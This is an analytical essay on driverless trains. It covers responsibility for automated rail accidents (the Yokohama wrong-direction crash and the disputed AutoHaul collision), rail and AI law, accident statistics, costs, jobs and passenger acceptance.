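Suppose a remote operator looks at a poor camera picture, tells a stopped train to continue, and the train hits a fallen tree. The operator's command helped cause the collision, as did the dirty camera and the staffing plan that left other trains waiting for the same operator. All three share causal responsibility, which does not imply fault. Legal responsibility is what a court or regulator assigns to a person or company, such as a conviction or a duty to pay compensation. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and depends largely on what people knew and what they could have done differently.

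A driver who passes a red signal often seems to bear all three kinds of responsibility. The three kinds are easier to separate on an automated railway, where the last person to give a command may have had little influence over the danger.

### Blame without control

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what such a machine does, it is hard to justify blaming either. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that people will too readily blame whoever is nearest, and calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

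People can get the blame for a system's failures on conventional trains too. In a fatal accident in February 2020, a passenger train entered a passing loop at Wallan, in the Australian state of Victoria, at more than 100 km/h and derailed. The brakes had gone on only about 100 metres before the loop. ONRSR's *Annual Report 2023-24*, from Australia's national rail safety regulator, explains that the company managing the track published its notices to trains on a web portal that the train operator could no longer access, and did not send them another way. The company had also switched off the signals, and the worker it assigned to accompany the crew had neither the knowledge nor the authority to advise on speed. Someone who knew only about the train's speed and late braking would think the driver was careless.

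In his paper for ERA, Brandenburger holds that whoever performs an action should also be responsible for it, a principle he considers important for both safety and staff acceptance. On this principle, a remote operator should be responsible for restarting a train only if they had enough information and time to decide otherwise, and the authority to refuse. If the railway had reduced the decision to pressing a button, the railway would be responsible.

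Others would say that the law can close any gap in responsibility by giving duties to organisations in advance. A company chooses the equipment, decides how many trains one person supervises, and can afford to pay compensation. It can be at fault even if no employee knew enough to deserve blame. This approach works well for deciding who should pay or face prosecution. It is less helpful to an employee whom the company disciplines afterwards, and it depends on the companies having settled which of them has each duty.

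### Yokohama: a train that left in the wrong direction

Trains on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama have run without staff since 1994. At 20:15 on 1 June 2019, a five-car train with 25 passengers left the terminus at Shin-Sugita in the wrong direction. It travelled about 25 metres and hit the buffer at the end of the track at 25 km/h, injuring 17 people, 12 of them seriously. Engineers had designed the buffer for impacts of up to 10 km/h.

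The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) traces the accident to a broken wire in the first car. The wire carried the command to run outbound and lay against the edge of a steel part, where vibration gradually wore through its insulation. It broke during an outbound trip less than an hour before the accident. In a reconstruction, the resulting short circuit lasted 0.27 seconds and did not trip the circuit breakers.

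The break had no immediate effect. When neither direction wire was live, the motor controllers kept the last direction in memory, which was the right one for that trip. The return trip used the inbound wire, which still worked. When the train next had to go outbound, neither wire was live, so the motors stayed set to inbound and drove the train into the buffer.

Several other pieces of equipment could have prevented this, but they used different information.

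| Equipment | Information it used | Result at departure |
|---|---|---|
| Trackside ATO | The train's report of which driving desk was active | Took the direction to be outbound and gave the command to depart |
| Motor controllers | The two direction wires, or the last direction if neither was live | Drove inbound |
| Reverse-movement detection | The direction wires and the rotation of the wheels | Did not act, because it had no direction to compare with the movement |
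| ATP | An antenna at the outbound end of the train | Allowed 40 km/h, because the antenna was still in the normal departure section |

The antenna reached the section that protects against overruns only after the train had hit the buffer, and the equipment then needed about half a second to recognise the new signal.

In the original design, the train was to report the state of its direction wires to the trackside equipment. The railway and the vehicle maker changed this during design reviews because a train that slightly overshoots its stopping point at a platform has to creep backwards, and the reported direction would then have disagreed with the commanded one. Instead, they had the train report which driving desk was active. This avoided the mismatch but removed a check that might have revealed the broken wire. The board found that all six other Japanese operators of driverless trains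 compared several sources of direction information and held the train if the sources disagreed.

The companies had also understood their duties differently. The railway thought its contract made the vehicle maker responsible for designing the whole train, including onboard equipment, and for making it work with the existing line. The vehicle maker thought its job was to build the body and connect the devices, while each device maker was responsible for the safety of its own product. It also said that device makers had withheld some technical information as trade secrets.

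The maker of the motor controllers regarded the direction memory as a standard feature and assumed that other equipment would check the direction wires before calling for power. The vehicle maker believed that the memory was used only in braking. The specification it had received described the memory but not what would happen if a command for power arrived while both wires were dead. The vehicle maker also considered reverse-movement detection an important protection against collisions, while its supplier considered it a subsidiary function for trains that roll back when starting uphill.

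The devices had worked well on other trains. The danger came from combining a motor controller from ordinary railways with a circuit based on the line's older trains, whose motor controllers had no direction memory. The railway and vehicle maker held 32 design review meetings, and there were another 31 with the device makers, but no one at any of them studied what would happen if the direction wire broke. The railway had never replaced its fleet before, and the vehicle maker had never designed a train for this type of line.

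The Japan Transport Safety Board does not assign blame, and no individual is obviously at fault. The workers who laid the wire could not see the steel edge behind the cables, and their manual did not mention it. Inspectors had difficulty seeing the spot once the car was finished. A monthly inspection 11 days before the accident recorded the wiring as good.

Supporters of organisational responsibility can fairly cite this case, because no organisation was in charge of making the parts safe in combination. But every company involved already had duties, and each could explain why the missing check was someone else's job. The board therefore recommended that companies agree on their roles before design begins, make some organisation responsible for integration, analyse possible failures systematically and verify the finished design. The technical remedy was much simpler. The motors now take power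 only if exactly one direction wire is live, and the emergency brake stops a train that moves when neither wire is live.

### AutoHaul: three accounts of one collision

An independent board established what had happened in Yokohama, but there is no comparable public account of the collision on Rio Tinto's driverless ore railway on 13 May 2024. The company, the regulator and the union described that collision differently.

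In its first statement, Rio Tinto said that an autonomous train had hit stationary wagons about 80 km from Karratha shortly after midnight (MacNamara, 2024, *Autonomous train derailment under investigation*). The collision affected three locomotives and 22 wagons, and nobody was nearby or hurt.

ONRSR initially said it had received a report that a recovery train had hit the broken-down train it was meant to recover. It was asking about the signalling and whether people had followed it. Its later annual report describes an autonomous train running into a stationary set of loaded wagons and does not mention a recovery train. By then, ONRSR was investigating whether Rio Tinto's management of project changes had affected the safety of the autonomous system.

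The most detailed account comes from the Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024). According to the union, events ran as follows:

1. At 20:05 on 12 May, an autonomous train with 240 loaded wagons broke apart, after applying too much power over a summit.
2. A crew took away the front part, leaving 222 wagons on the line.
3. A relief locomotive with drivers aboard waited for an "on-site" override, a command that lets a staffed locomotive approach a disabled train.
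4. The control room sent the override to the wrong train, an autonomous one approaching from the south with nobody aboard.
5. At about 00:10, workers at the northern end of the wagons heard a mayday call warning of a possible collision.
6. At about 00:23, the autonomous train hit the southern end.

The union made the claim about the override and stated it as a belief. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) cites a newspaper report that Rio Tinto suspended the override procedure. The union treats the suspension as tacit confirmation, but a company might well suspend a procedure as a precaution while it investigates. Rio Tinto said it was confident after its reviews that the signalling, AutoHaul and its operating procedures were safe.

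The union and the company also disagree about whether anyone was nearby. The union counts six workers, two aboard the disabled train and four within metres of it. The company said nobody was in the vicinity, perhaps because the workers would have been more than 2 km from the point of impact, at roughly 10 metres a wagon. However, they were working on the train that the second train hit.

The union's times put the mayday call 13 minutes before the collision. None of the three accounts explains why the control room did not stop the train in that time. The times may be wrong, since the union also says that the workers escaped only moments before the collision.

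If the union is right about the override, the controller who sent it and the supervisor who had to approve it both contributed to the accident. The union does not want either of them blamed and argues that the command should never have been available for a train in autonomous operation. This fits Brandenburger's principle, because whoever specified the software could have made it reject the command for any train without a driver, while a controller could only try to avoid mistakes.

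An official finding would settle much of this, but it may not come from an independent investigator. Mining Monthly reported that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents without apportioning blame, was not following up the collision. ONRSR's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) lists no outcome for the collision, although it reports charges from three other investigations. As of mid-2025, the regulator had not said publicly who, if anyone, had failed in a duty.

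### Whether a driver would have stopped either train

A driver would probably have helped in Yokohama. If the train accelerated evenly to 25 km/h over 24.5 metres, it took about seven seconds to reach the buffer. Brakes that slow the train by 1 metre per second squared would have stopped it short if they had taken hold within about five seconds of the train starting to move. A driver at the outbound end would have felt the train move backwards almost at once, and even braking a little too late would have reduced the force of the impact. The board says more generally that a railway can expect a crew on board to detect abnormal movement, but on an unattended train the system itself must do it.

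The AutoHaul case is less certain. The Mining and Energy Union argues that a driver would have recognised that the override was meant for another train. A driver also has 30 seconds to respond to the override before the train brakes automatically. Both safeguards would have taken effect well before the wagons came into view. A driver who had accepted the override or missed the mistake would have been much less useful, because it was after midnight and a loaded ore train travelling at 70 km/h and slowing by 0.25 metres per second squared needs about 760 metres to stop.

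Other Australian accidents show that drivers do not reliably prevent this type of collision. ATSB's *Multiple safety actions taken in response to Weipa train collision* (2023) describes a driver who could not slow an empty ore train in time to avoid stationary wagons. ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66, at Jumperkine, Western Australia* (2024) describes a fatal accident in which a train with a driver on board hit another train standing at a signal. Investigators drew lessons about fatigue from the accident.

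A 2022 collision in Queensland is closer to the union's account of AutoHaul. A controller extended a train's permission to proceed but had little means of checking that the track was clear. According to the ATSB's *Ore train collision near Cloncurry final report*, this made the railway rely more on the crew to see an obstruction in time, which may not always be possible.

Staff can still override a safety system by mistake when a train has no driver. In April 2025 a driverless Sydney Metro train left a station with a door open and reached 99 km/h before it stopped in a tunnel. Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, examined the interlock that should prevent this, the procedure for isolating a door, staff training and how staff communicated. In 2018 a Jubilee line train with an operator in the cab ran with its doors open after a similar breakdown in protection.

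Drivers would therefore add a real chance of interrupting the chain of events, greater in Yokohama than in the Pilbara. A simple automatic check, if someone had thought to require it, could have done this more reliably in both places.

### How rail safety law divides the duties

European law gives the main responsibility to the companies that run the railway. Under the Railway Safety Directive of 2016, train operators and infrastructure managers (the companies in charge of the track and signalling) must each control the risks in their own part of the system, including risks from the equipment and services they buy. Manufacturers and maintenance companies must supply products that operators can use safely under the conditions the supplier specifies.

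Independent assessors have a narrower role. When a company proposes a significant change, EU risk assessment rules require an independent body to examine how the company identified and controlled the hazards. The company must also coordinate with others whose equipment or work the change affects. It remains responsible for the decision even if the assessment is favourable.

These rules would cover much of what went wrong in Yokohama, but not all of it. An operator can be responsible for controlling the risk from a motor controller but unable to examine it, because the supplier keeps the details secret or the operator employs too few engineers. The contract then has to give the operator, or another company acting as integrator, a right to the information. The Railway Safety Directive also excludes metros, so national law determines how duties are divided on most driverless passenger lines.

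Australia's Rail Safety National Law similarly allows several parties to have the same duty at once, and none of them can pass it to another by contract. Under this law, ONRSR has recently charged an infrastructure manager over a fatal electrocution and a contractor over a 30-tonne trailer that ran away for more than 1.5 km. It also charged both a train operator and a contractor after a freight train hit an excavator left on the track.

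Some cases end without a court deciding who was at fault. After the Jumperkine collision, the freight operator Pacific National faced four charges and offered an *Enforceable Voluntary Undertaking* (2026), first accepted in 2023 and since amended, as an alternative to continued prosecution. Its measures included managing fatigue better and trialling sensors to help drivers. Arc Infrastructure, which managed the track, also gave an undertaking, according to ATSB's *Train collision highlights shared responsibility of train drivers and operators*. Such agreements can improve safety sooner than a prosecution might, but they leave less public guidance on where one company's duty ends and another's begins.

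Those boundaries also cause problems on conventional railways. ORR's *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways* refers to longstanding weaknesses at the boundaries between organisations, and expresses hope that a single body, Great British Railways, will simplify accountability. Driverless operation adds software suppliers, radio networks and remote control centres to the organisations that have to work together.

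### AI law and product liability

The EU's AI Act of 2024 concerns systems that infer their outputs from data, so it would normally cover a machine-learned obstacle detector but not rule-based ATP. It would not have covered the kind of wiring and control logic that failed in Yokohama.

The Act leaves main-line trains mostly to rail law, even for learned systems. It requires the European Commission to take the technical requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules for rail equipment. Those requirements include risk management, suitable training data, automatic logs and a design that people can oversee. Until the Commission writes them into rail rules, most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to a supplier of AI safety equipment for main-line trains. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products to August 2028, but that date matters mainly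 to industries that the Act regulates directly.

The Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Commission does not have to carry this duty over into rail rules. This matters for remote operators because a future rail rule could require a detector that a person is able to oversee, without requiring the railway to give that person enough time or authority to do it. National rail law or the railway's own safety management would then have to impose that requirement.

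The AI Act's high-risk rules are less certain to apply to metros. The rail equipment law named in the Act excludes metros, and the Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes road traffic but not railways. A learned obstacle detector on a metro may therefore fall outside the high-risk rules unless another product law covers it.

Peleska and colleagues point out that an autonomous train's control system must apply the laws and ethical rules once left to the driver. Developers then have to show that they have implemented those rules correctly. Unlike a driver, the software cannot consider a rule's purpose in an unusual situation and can only apply the version its developers chose.

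Product liability deals with compensation after an accident. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if negligence isn't proven. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one under certain conditions. This could help an injured passenger who has no access to a supplier's code or training data.

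Under these rules, an injured passenger in a case like Yokohama would probably have a good claim against the vehicle maker because it made the finished product, whatever its suppliers had assumed. The motor controller's maker could argue that its component was sound and the train's design was at fault, but the passenger would not have to resolve that dispute. The passenger could generally also claim against the train operator, because European rules on rail passengers' rights make it liable for injuries from railway accidents, with exceptions for causes outside its control.

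The companies still would not know from these rules who had to find the fault beforehand. Claims against a manufacturer also normally lapse ten years after the product entered the market, or later for injuries that take time to appear, but many trains run for thirty years or more. A substantial modification can start a new period, so a railway that replaces an old train's control software could legally become a manufacturer.

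### What each course must provide

Duties need to be clear whether a railway replaces people with machines or has them share the work. Removing people leaves no one beside the equipment to notice a mistake, while sharing the work makes it harder to establish who had control.

| Requirement | Substitution | Collaborative design |
|---|---|---|
| Event records | Commands sent, commands received, actual movement and software version | The same, plus the operator's picture, calls, alarms and each change of control |
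| Authority to stop | Equipment stops the train without waiting for a person | Attendants, remote operators and controllers can also stop it without permission |
| Training | Maintenance, recovery and rarely used overrides | The same, plus regular practice in taking over |
| Named duties | One organisation integrates the system, and named staff approve overrides | The same, plus one identifiable person or system in control at every moment |

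The Yokohama train's recorder logged the loss of the outbound signal when the wire broke, but no alarm reached the control room, so the information was useful only to investigators. A railway without drivers would benefit from software that checks such records for contradictions, such as an outbound train with no outbound signal at its motors. Train and trackside records also need a common clock. In Yokohama, investigators had to correct the train's times to match the trackside equipment.

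The design by Peleska and colleagues includes a recorder for safety-relevant decisions, but it allows engineers to build the recorder to a lower safety standard than ATP because a faulty recorder cannot move the train. That is reasonable for preventing collisions, but less reassuring for a remote operator who may need the record to show that the picture was frozen when the system prompted them for a decision.

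Authority to stop a train helps only if there is time to use it. In Yokohama the train hit the buffer about eight seconds after it started, and the dispatchers learned of the accident from an emergency brake indication and a passenger's call. They then stopped the other trains, but no extra authority would have let them save the first one. On the AutoHaul line, if the 13-minute warning is correct, a controller with a working stop command should have had plenty of time.

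Automation can also change ordinary work in ways that conflict with training. The union says AutoHaul has reduced what controllers can see and made it harder for drivers to stay competent. If so, a railway that still sends drivers to recover broken trains has to pay for regular practice. *Reasons for runaway train* (Chan, 2022) describes a related problem in a 2018 runaway elsewhere in the Pilbara, where unclear communication of a safety-critical action to drivers contributed to the accident.

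### What accident rates can show

One might hope to settle the argument by comparing accident rates on trains with and without drivers. The difficulty is that serious accidents are rare. If a railway has r fatal accidents per kilometre on average and runs D kilometres, the chance that it has none is

P = e^(−rD)

Suppose trains with drivers have one fatal accident in every 100 million km, and a driverless line has run 20 million km without one. An equally safe line would have an 82% chance of that record, and a line twice as dangerous would have a 67% chance, so the record barely distinguishes between them.

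A single fatal accident would make the driverless line look much more dangerous than the trains with drivers, because its measured rate would be five times theirs. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about an eighth of their rate to 28 times it. The operator would need to run about 300 million km without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that the driverless line was no more dangerous.

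A small line could not realistically collect that much evidence. The Yokohama train had covered about 522,000 km in a little over six years. At that rate, 16 trains would need more than 200 years to reach 300 million km. The world's driverless metros would together reach that distance far sooner, but their combined record would mix very different lines.

Safety comparisons also depend on the measure used. Deaths per passenger-kilometre cannot be calculated for an ore train, which has no passengers. A count of injuries would leave out the AutoHaul collision, which injured no one, although six people may have been working on the wagons. A count of all collisions would include minor bumps in depots, which some railways may report more carefully than others.

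Chance also affects yearly totals, so a bad year can occur even while safety is improving over the long term. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* notes a relatively high number of investigations into fatal accidents on railways it describes as "statistically ever-safer".

Accident rates can still rule out extreme claims. If driverless trains were hundreds of times more dangerous than trains with drivers, that would be clear from the metros' records by now. Rates can also reveal a large change in frequent events such as trespassing, because a line records enough of them within a few years. They are much less useful for approving a new design. The Yokohama line had run without staff for 25 years, but the trains with the direction memory entered service only in 2011, so the safe running before then was with different trains.

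## Capacity, cost, jobs and public acceptance

Accident records are rarely enough to determine whether a railway should remove its drivers, so the decision often depends on capacity and money. Many of the gains that supporters promise come from better signalling, which a railway can install while keeping its drivers. WMATA has estimated how much signalling contributes on its Washington network by comparing the benefits of CBTC signalling alone with those of full automation, including platform doors.

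| Benefit | Share from CBTC alone | Share added by full automation and platform doors |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 72% | 28% |
| Reliability | 55% | 45% |
| Efficiency | 16% | 84% |
| Safety | 5% | 95% |

These are projections, not measurements, by an authority that wants to build the whole package. The pattern is still plausible, because capacity depends mainly on how closely trains can follow each other, while efficiency depends heavily on how many people it takes to run them.

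### Gains that leave the driver in place

The number of trains a line can carry in an hour is 3,600 divided by the headway, the time in seconds between one train and the next. WMATA can schedule at most 24 trains an hour, or one every 150 seconds, and expects modernisation to allow at least 30, or one every 120 seconds. London's Victoria line, which operates at GoA2 with a driver in every cab, already runs up to 36. *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) used data from 23 metro lines and found that automated lines could run up to 42, a headway of 86 seconds compared with 100 on the Victoria line. Most of the improvement over older signalling is therefore available at GoA2.

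Removing the driver saves more time at the terminus, where nobody has to walk to the cab at the other end of the train, but a railway can automate that reversal without automating the rest of the journey. London's Elizabeth line runs at GoA2 through the city centre and, according to WMATA, uses GoA3 to reverse trains at terminals.

Platform doors can reduce capacity. In *Operational impacts of platform doors in metros*, Barron, Canavan and colleagues used data from 33 metro systems and found that the doors add between 4 and 15 seconds to each stop, partly because they take time to open and close. If the busiest station on a line with a 120-second headway had this delay, and nothing offset it, capacity would fall from 30 trains an hour to between 27 and 29. WMATA expects to recover some of the time, because trains can enter a crowded station at full speed when doors protect the platform edge.

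Faster round trips also reduce the number of trains needed. On Washington's Red Line, WMATA expects the round trip to fall from 136 minutes to 126 with CBTC and 118 with full automation. To run a train every three minutes, it would need 48 trains with today's signalling, 44 with CBTC and 42 with full automation, so two thirds of the saving comes from the signalling. The extra eight minutes saved by full automation are less certain, because the doors could add 4 to 15 seconds at each of about 52 station stops, or 3.5 to 13 minutes per round trip, unless WMATA's estimate already allows for this.

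Energy savings don't depend on removing the driver from the cab either. WMATA expects CBTC to cut spending on traction power by up to 15%, but power makes up only about 20% of the variable cost of running trains, so the total would fall by at most about 3%. *Automatic Train Operation*, a page from Germany's rail digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, lists better punctuality, lower energy use and less wear among the advantages of ATO on main lines, but gives no measurements. Europe's Rail expects similar gains and forecasts that reaching their full potential will probably require GoA3 or GoA4.

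Few before-and-after measurements exist, and the improvement in Paris came with new trains, signalling and platform doors as well as driverless running. Cohen and colleagues found that automated lines seemed more reliable, but they had little data. A railway could separate the effects by running CBTC with drivers for a few years before removing them. WMATA would rather install CBTC and platform doors together on each line, because that costs less and causes less disruption. That is sensible for passengers, but WMATA would be unable to tell how much of any improvement came from removing the drivers.

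### Gains that need an empty cab

The clearest benefit of removing the driver is cheaper extra trains. If adding a given amount of service costs 100 today, WMATA estimates it would cost 96 with CBTC and 59 with full automation. Nearly all of the reduction comes from not staffing each additional train.

This matters most outside the rush hour, when there are spare trains in the depot and room on the track. Suppose a line runs one long train every ten minutes in the evening. Running a half-length train every five minutes instead would provide the same number of seats and cut the average wait from five minutes to 2.5 for passengers who turn up at random. If each train needed a driver, the change would double the driving hours. The benefit is smaller in the rush hour, when the number of trains or the signalling is more likely to limit the service.

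A driverless railway can also add trains at short notice, as Paris did on Line 1, while a railway with drivers has to pay some of them to be on standby. After a disruption, drivers may be in the wrong places or near the end of their permitted hours when the track is clear again. Unattended trains avoid that problem, but one that fails between stations may wait longer for help. The net effect on recovery depends on whether late trains or breakdowns cause more disruption on the line.

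### An illustrative cost case

A hypothetical metro line runs 20 trains for 20 hours a day, every day of the year, which amounts to 146,000 train-hours. If each driver spends 1,000 hours a year driving, the line needs 146 drivers, and at €70,000 each they cost €10.22 million a year. After conversion, the railway employs 60 new roving staff at €55,000 each, which costs €3.3 million a year. The labour saving is €6.92 million a year.

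The conversion costs €200 million, which the railway repays in equal instalments. The yearly payment is

A = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where C is the capital, r the interest rate and n the number of years. At 4% over 30 years, A is €11.57 million. The railway is therefore about €4.6 million a year worse off, and labour savings alone would justify spending only about €120 million.

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

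| Assumption changed | Annual gain or loss |
|---|---|
| None | −€4.6 million |
| No roving staff at all | −€1.3 million |
| An attendant on every train, at €55,000, instead of roving staff | −€9.4 million |
| Interest at 2% | −€2.0 million |
| Interest at 6% | −€7.6 million |
| Each driver drives 700 hours a year | −€0.3 million |
| Half the capital would have gone on renewals anyway | +€1.1 million |
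| 40 trains, with the same capital and roving staff | +€5.6 million |

The last two rows show why busy lines with worn-out equipment are the best candidates. Doubling the number of trains doubles the total wage bill for drivers but not the number of platforms that need doors. The 40-train figure is somewhat too favourable, because the extra trains would need equipment too. Even if rising wages made the labour saving grow by 1.5% a year in real terms, it would be worth about €143 million over 30 years, well short of €200 million.

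The case for automation depends heavily on how many hours each driver spends driving, which is determined by working agreements as well as technology. *Train Driver Productivity*, from the international benchmarking group Community of Metros, found that metros with more flexible labour rules got more work from each driver. A railway whose drivers average only 700 driving hours a year will find automation attractive, but raising that average to 1,000 would save €4.4 million a year without any construction, although drivers might not agree to the change.

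An attendant on every train removes most of the labour saving. Community of Metros' *Unattended Train Operation* reports that some metros, for customer service and other reasons, put attendants on all their trains even on GoA4 lines, which can run without them. It calls lines staffed this way "Attended GoA4".

The example leaves out the value of better service. If the line carries 100,000 passengers a day and their time is worth €12 an hour, saving each of them 38 seconds per trip would cover the €4.6 million shortfall. However, the saving has to come from removing the driver, not from signalling the railway could have bought separately. On a trip with six stops, the extra time for platform doors could cancel most of the 38-second saving or even exceed it.

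Two metros in the study by Cohen and colleagues estimated a return on investment of 10% to 15%. To earn 10%, the example line would need benefits of about €21 million a year, three times its labour saving. The metros may have had busier lines or lower costs, or counted benefits other than wage savings. They were also only two of the seven metros that supplied information on capital costs. Those costs were higher for lines that could run unattended.

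Washington's figures follow much the same pattern as the example. For the Red Line, WMATA gives these upper estimates of annual benefits:

| Annual benefit | CBTC only | Full automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower operating costs | $6 million | $13 million | $7 million |
| New revenue | $10 million | $14 million | $4 million |
| Benefits to the region, mainly time and lives saved | $58 million | $93 million | $35 million |

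Full automation with platform doors at every station would cost about $1.8 billion, compared with $0.9 to $1.1 billion for CBTC alone. Spread over 30 years at 4%, the extra $0.7 to $0.9 billion comes to $40 to $52 million a year. The extra benefits are worth $46 million a year, so the additional spending roughly breaks even. Only $7 million of those benefits comes from lower operating costs. The calculation is rough because the capital figures include future inflation and the annual benefits leave out savings on railcars and depots. WMATA's own totals are more favourable, with benefits over 30 years of $8.0 billion for full automation and $4.4 billion for CBTC. Those totals also include inflation, which increases benefits more than costs because the benefits come later.

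Main-line business cases are harder to transfer from one railway to another because geography, finances and traffic differ, as van den Berg, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) find in *DATO Business Case*, a study for Europe's Rail. The party that pays may also gain little. In their illustrative case of GoA2 on a Dutch line, the infrastructure manager and train operator have to buy the equipment, but the benefits go especially to society. The researchers lacked detailed data on the size of many effects, so the case demonstrates their method more than it supports GoA2.

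Isberner (2025), in *Automated train preparation and operation*, calculated how much a German regional line would save on staff if remote operators each handled between one and ten trains, and treated the saving as a target cost for the technology. Moving from one train per operator to three cuts the number of operators by two thirds, but moving from three to ten removes only another 23% of the original number. Waiting times rise steeply when operators are busy, and a railway would lose fairly little of the saving by employing more operators than the minimum.

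### Washington, Los Angeles and Honolulu

In April 2026 WMATA's board endorsed the modernisation of the Red Line, and its six-year capital programme includes $913 million for the project. WMATA has put the total cost at $1.6 billion, with platform doors at 20 of the line's 27 stations. It hopes federal grants will pay for about 40% of the capital cost, which would cover nearly all of the shortfall. McMurray reports that trains could run with nobody in the cab in 2033 at the earliest.

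WMATA's position on staff has changed. In early 2025 it suggested moving operators out of the cab and making them train attendants, WTOP reported. By December it was aiming for GoA4. An official called having an operator on every train a significant cost, according to meeting minutes from WMATA (2026). Randy Clarke has said that the project is not about getting rid of employees. The two statements are consistent only if WMATA uses the same workforce to run many more trains. In that case, the savings would come from expanding service at a lower cost, not from a smaller wage bill.

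Amalgamated Transit Union Local 689, which represents Washington's operators, says it isn't opposed to progress but considers full automation premature (Ryan, 2026, *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line*). Its spokesperson, Benjamin Lynn, wants WMATA to deal first with roughly $15 billion of repairs it has already identified, and worries about job losses and passengers' safety. The repair argument is stronger against platform doors and GoA4 than against new signalling, since the Red Line's ageing signals need replacing anyway.

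Nationally, the Transport Workers Union takes a harder line. Its president, John Samuelsen, told McMurray that automation is "a catastrophe waiting to happen" and that unions have fought it off in New York and elsewhere. The union has an interest in the outcome, as do the suppliers and managers who favor automation. WMATA should still answer the objection about evacuation, which it can do only by specifying how many staff will be near the trains and how quickly they can reach them.

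Los Angeles's proposed Sepulveda line would be driverless from the start. It would run under the Santa Monica Mountains between the Westside and the San Fernando Valley, with platform doors and shorter, more frequent trains than the city's existing subway. The project is still under environmental review. The economic case is easier than Washington's because a new line has no drivers to displace and no old equipment to work around. The route is less favourable, because a stranded train is hard to reach in a long tunnel under mountains.

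The main American example for supporters of automation is Honolulu's Skyline, which opened in 2023 and expanded in 2025. David King, who studies urban planning at Arizona State University, told McMurray that automated transit has to keep a perfect record to retain the public's trust, because people tolerate failures by private companies that they would not accept from the state. WMATA drove its trains manually for 15 years after the Fort Totten crash, which supports his view.

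Removing drivers doesn't guarantee that a line can cover its costs, because even a driverless train is expensive to run when it has few passengers. Jacksonville, Florida, plans to halt its driverless Skyway indefinitely because of budget cuts, despite earlier plans for a larger automated system.

### Jobs and skills

Cohen and colleagues found that unattended operation could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%. The saving in wages also depends on whether the remaining staff earn more, which is likely if they combine customer service with recovering trains. In the cost example, jobs fall from 146 to 60, or by 59%.

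A fall of that size need not mean dismissals. If 5% of the 146 drivers leave or retire each year and the railway doesn't replace them, about 97 remain after eight years, roughly how long Paris took to convert Line 1, from approval to completion. Sixty could take the roving jobs, leaving 37 to place elsewhere. But the railway still needs all 146 drivers until the changeover begins, so it would have to cover the gap with overtime, temporary drivers or staff from other lines.

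The conversion of Line 1 in Paris, which relied partly on moving drivers to other lines, is good evidence that a large metro can automate one line without a confrontation over jobs. It is weaker evidence for a city that plans to automate all its lines, as Washington does over about 15 years, because each conversion leaves fewer driving jobs for the next line's drivers to move into.

Collaborative design also changes jobs, sometimes for the worse. On JR Kyushu's Kashii line, attendants without a driving licence are replacing licensed drivers, so the number of people on board may stay the same while the skill required falls. A GoA2 driver keeps the job but gets much less practice at driving. Remote operators may get more varied work, but their control room could be far from where the drivers live. A union that negotiates only over the number of jobs could miss these changes.

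According to WMATA, the transit officials who reviewed Washington's plans recommended identifying the new roles and skills, planning the training and involving the workforce continuously. Research loosely supports involving the workforce. Lo and colleagues, who also ran the Dutch control-room simulation, reviewed 14 publications on introducing new technology in transport, five of them about railways. The factor most often reported to help was involving the people affected (43% of publications), and the most common obstacle was complex or unreliable systems (50%). These percentages don't measure how much difference each factor made.

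Some unions are preparing for automation before anyone has proposed it. *Public transport drivers tease out how to respond* (Tranum, 2026) describes a seminar in Dublin in September 2026 where the union SIPTU brought together about two dozen bus, train and tram drivers to discuss automation. Ireland's transport department told the newspaper that it had no current plans to automate any of the city's services. Such early talks give drivers a chance to influence the design of the new jobs, which is much harder once a railway has ordered the trains.

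### What passengers say and what they ride

In a survey published in 2026, Lo and colleagues asked 519 people in 23 European countries about automated trains. The researchers recruited most of them through a commercial panel, which paid €1.50 per response, and some through social media. The average age was 37, 61% were men, and nearly half lived in southern Europe. About 44% had used a train less than once a month or not at all in the past year. The sample is therefore not representative of Europeans or of regular passengers.

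Respondents read a description of each grade and chose the one they found most acceptable. GoA3 came first with 47%, followed by GoA2 with 36%, GoA1 with 10% and GoA4 with 7%. Because the question measured only first choices, the GoA4 figure may exclude people who prefer an attendant but would travel without one, although the report treats it as the share who accept unattended trains. In a separate question about who should drive, 53% had no preference between a person and an autonomous system, 35% preferred a person and 12% preferred automation. Average support for introducing autonomous trains was 3.56 out of 5.

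The reasons mostly concern help on board. On a scale from 1 to 5, the need for staff on the train averaged 3.81, anxiety about cyberattacks 3.55 and general apprehension 3.0. The researchers call cybersecurity the predominant concern, although the need for staff had a higher average. People who wanted staff on board were less likely to choose the higher grades of automation, while those who accepted remote help were more likely to support automation. In earlier interviews and focus groups that the researchers reviewed, passengers expressed fear of being left alone during an assault or a medical emergency.

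Millions of people ride driverless metros, which is compatible with these preferences. Passengers choose a metro line because it goes where they need to go, and on a converted line they can't wait for a train with a driver. Heavy use shows that few people dislike unattended trains enough to give up a convenient journey, but not that they would choose them over trains with drivers. The survey also asked about trains in general, and someone picturing an empty regional train at night could reasonably answer differently from someone picturing Line 1 at noon.

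Familiarity may account for part of the difference. In an earlier survey by Pakusch and Bossauer, cited in the review, 78% of all respondents accepted autonomous transport, compared with 88% of those who had already used it. People who like new technology may be more likely to try it, so the gap probably overstates the effect of experience. Surveying the same passengers before and after a conversion would be a better test. WMATA reports that passengers elsewhere give lines with platform doors the highest satisfaction ratings, though many of those lines also have newer trains and stations.

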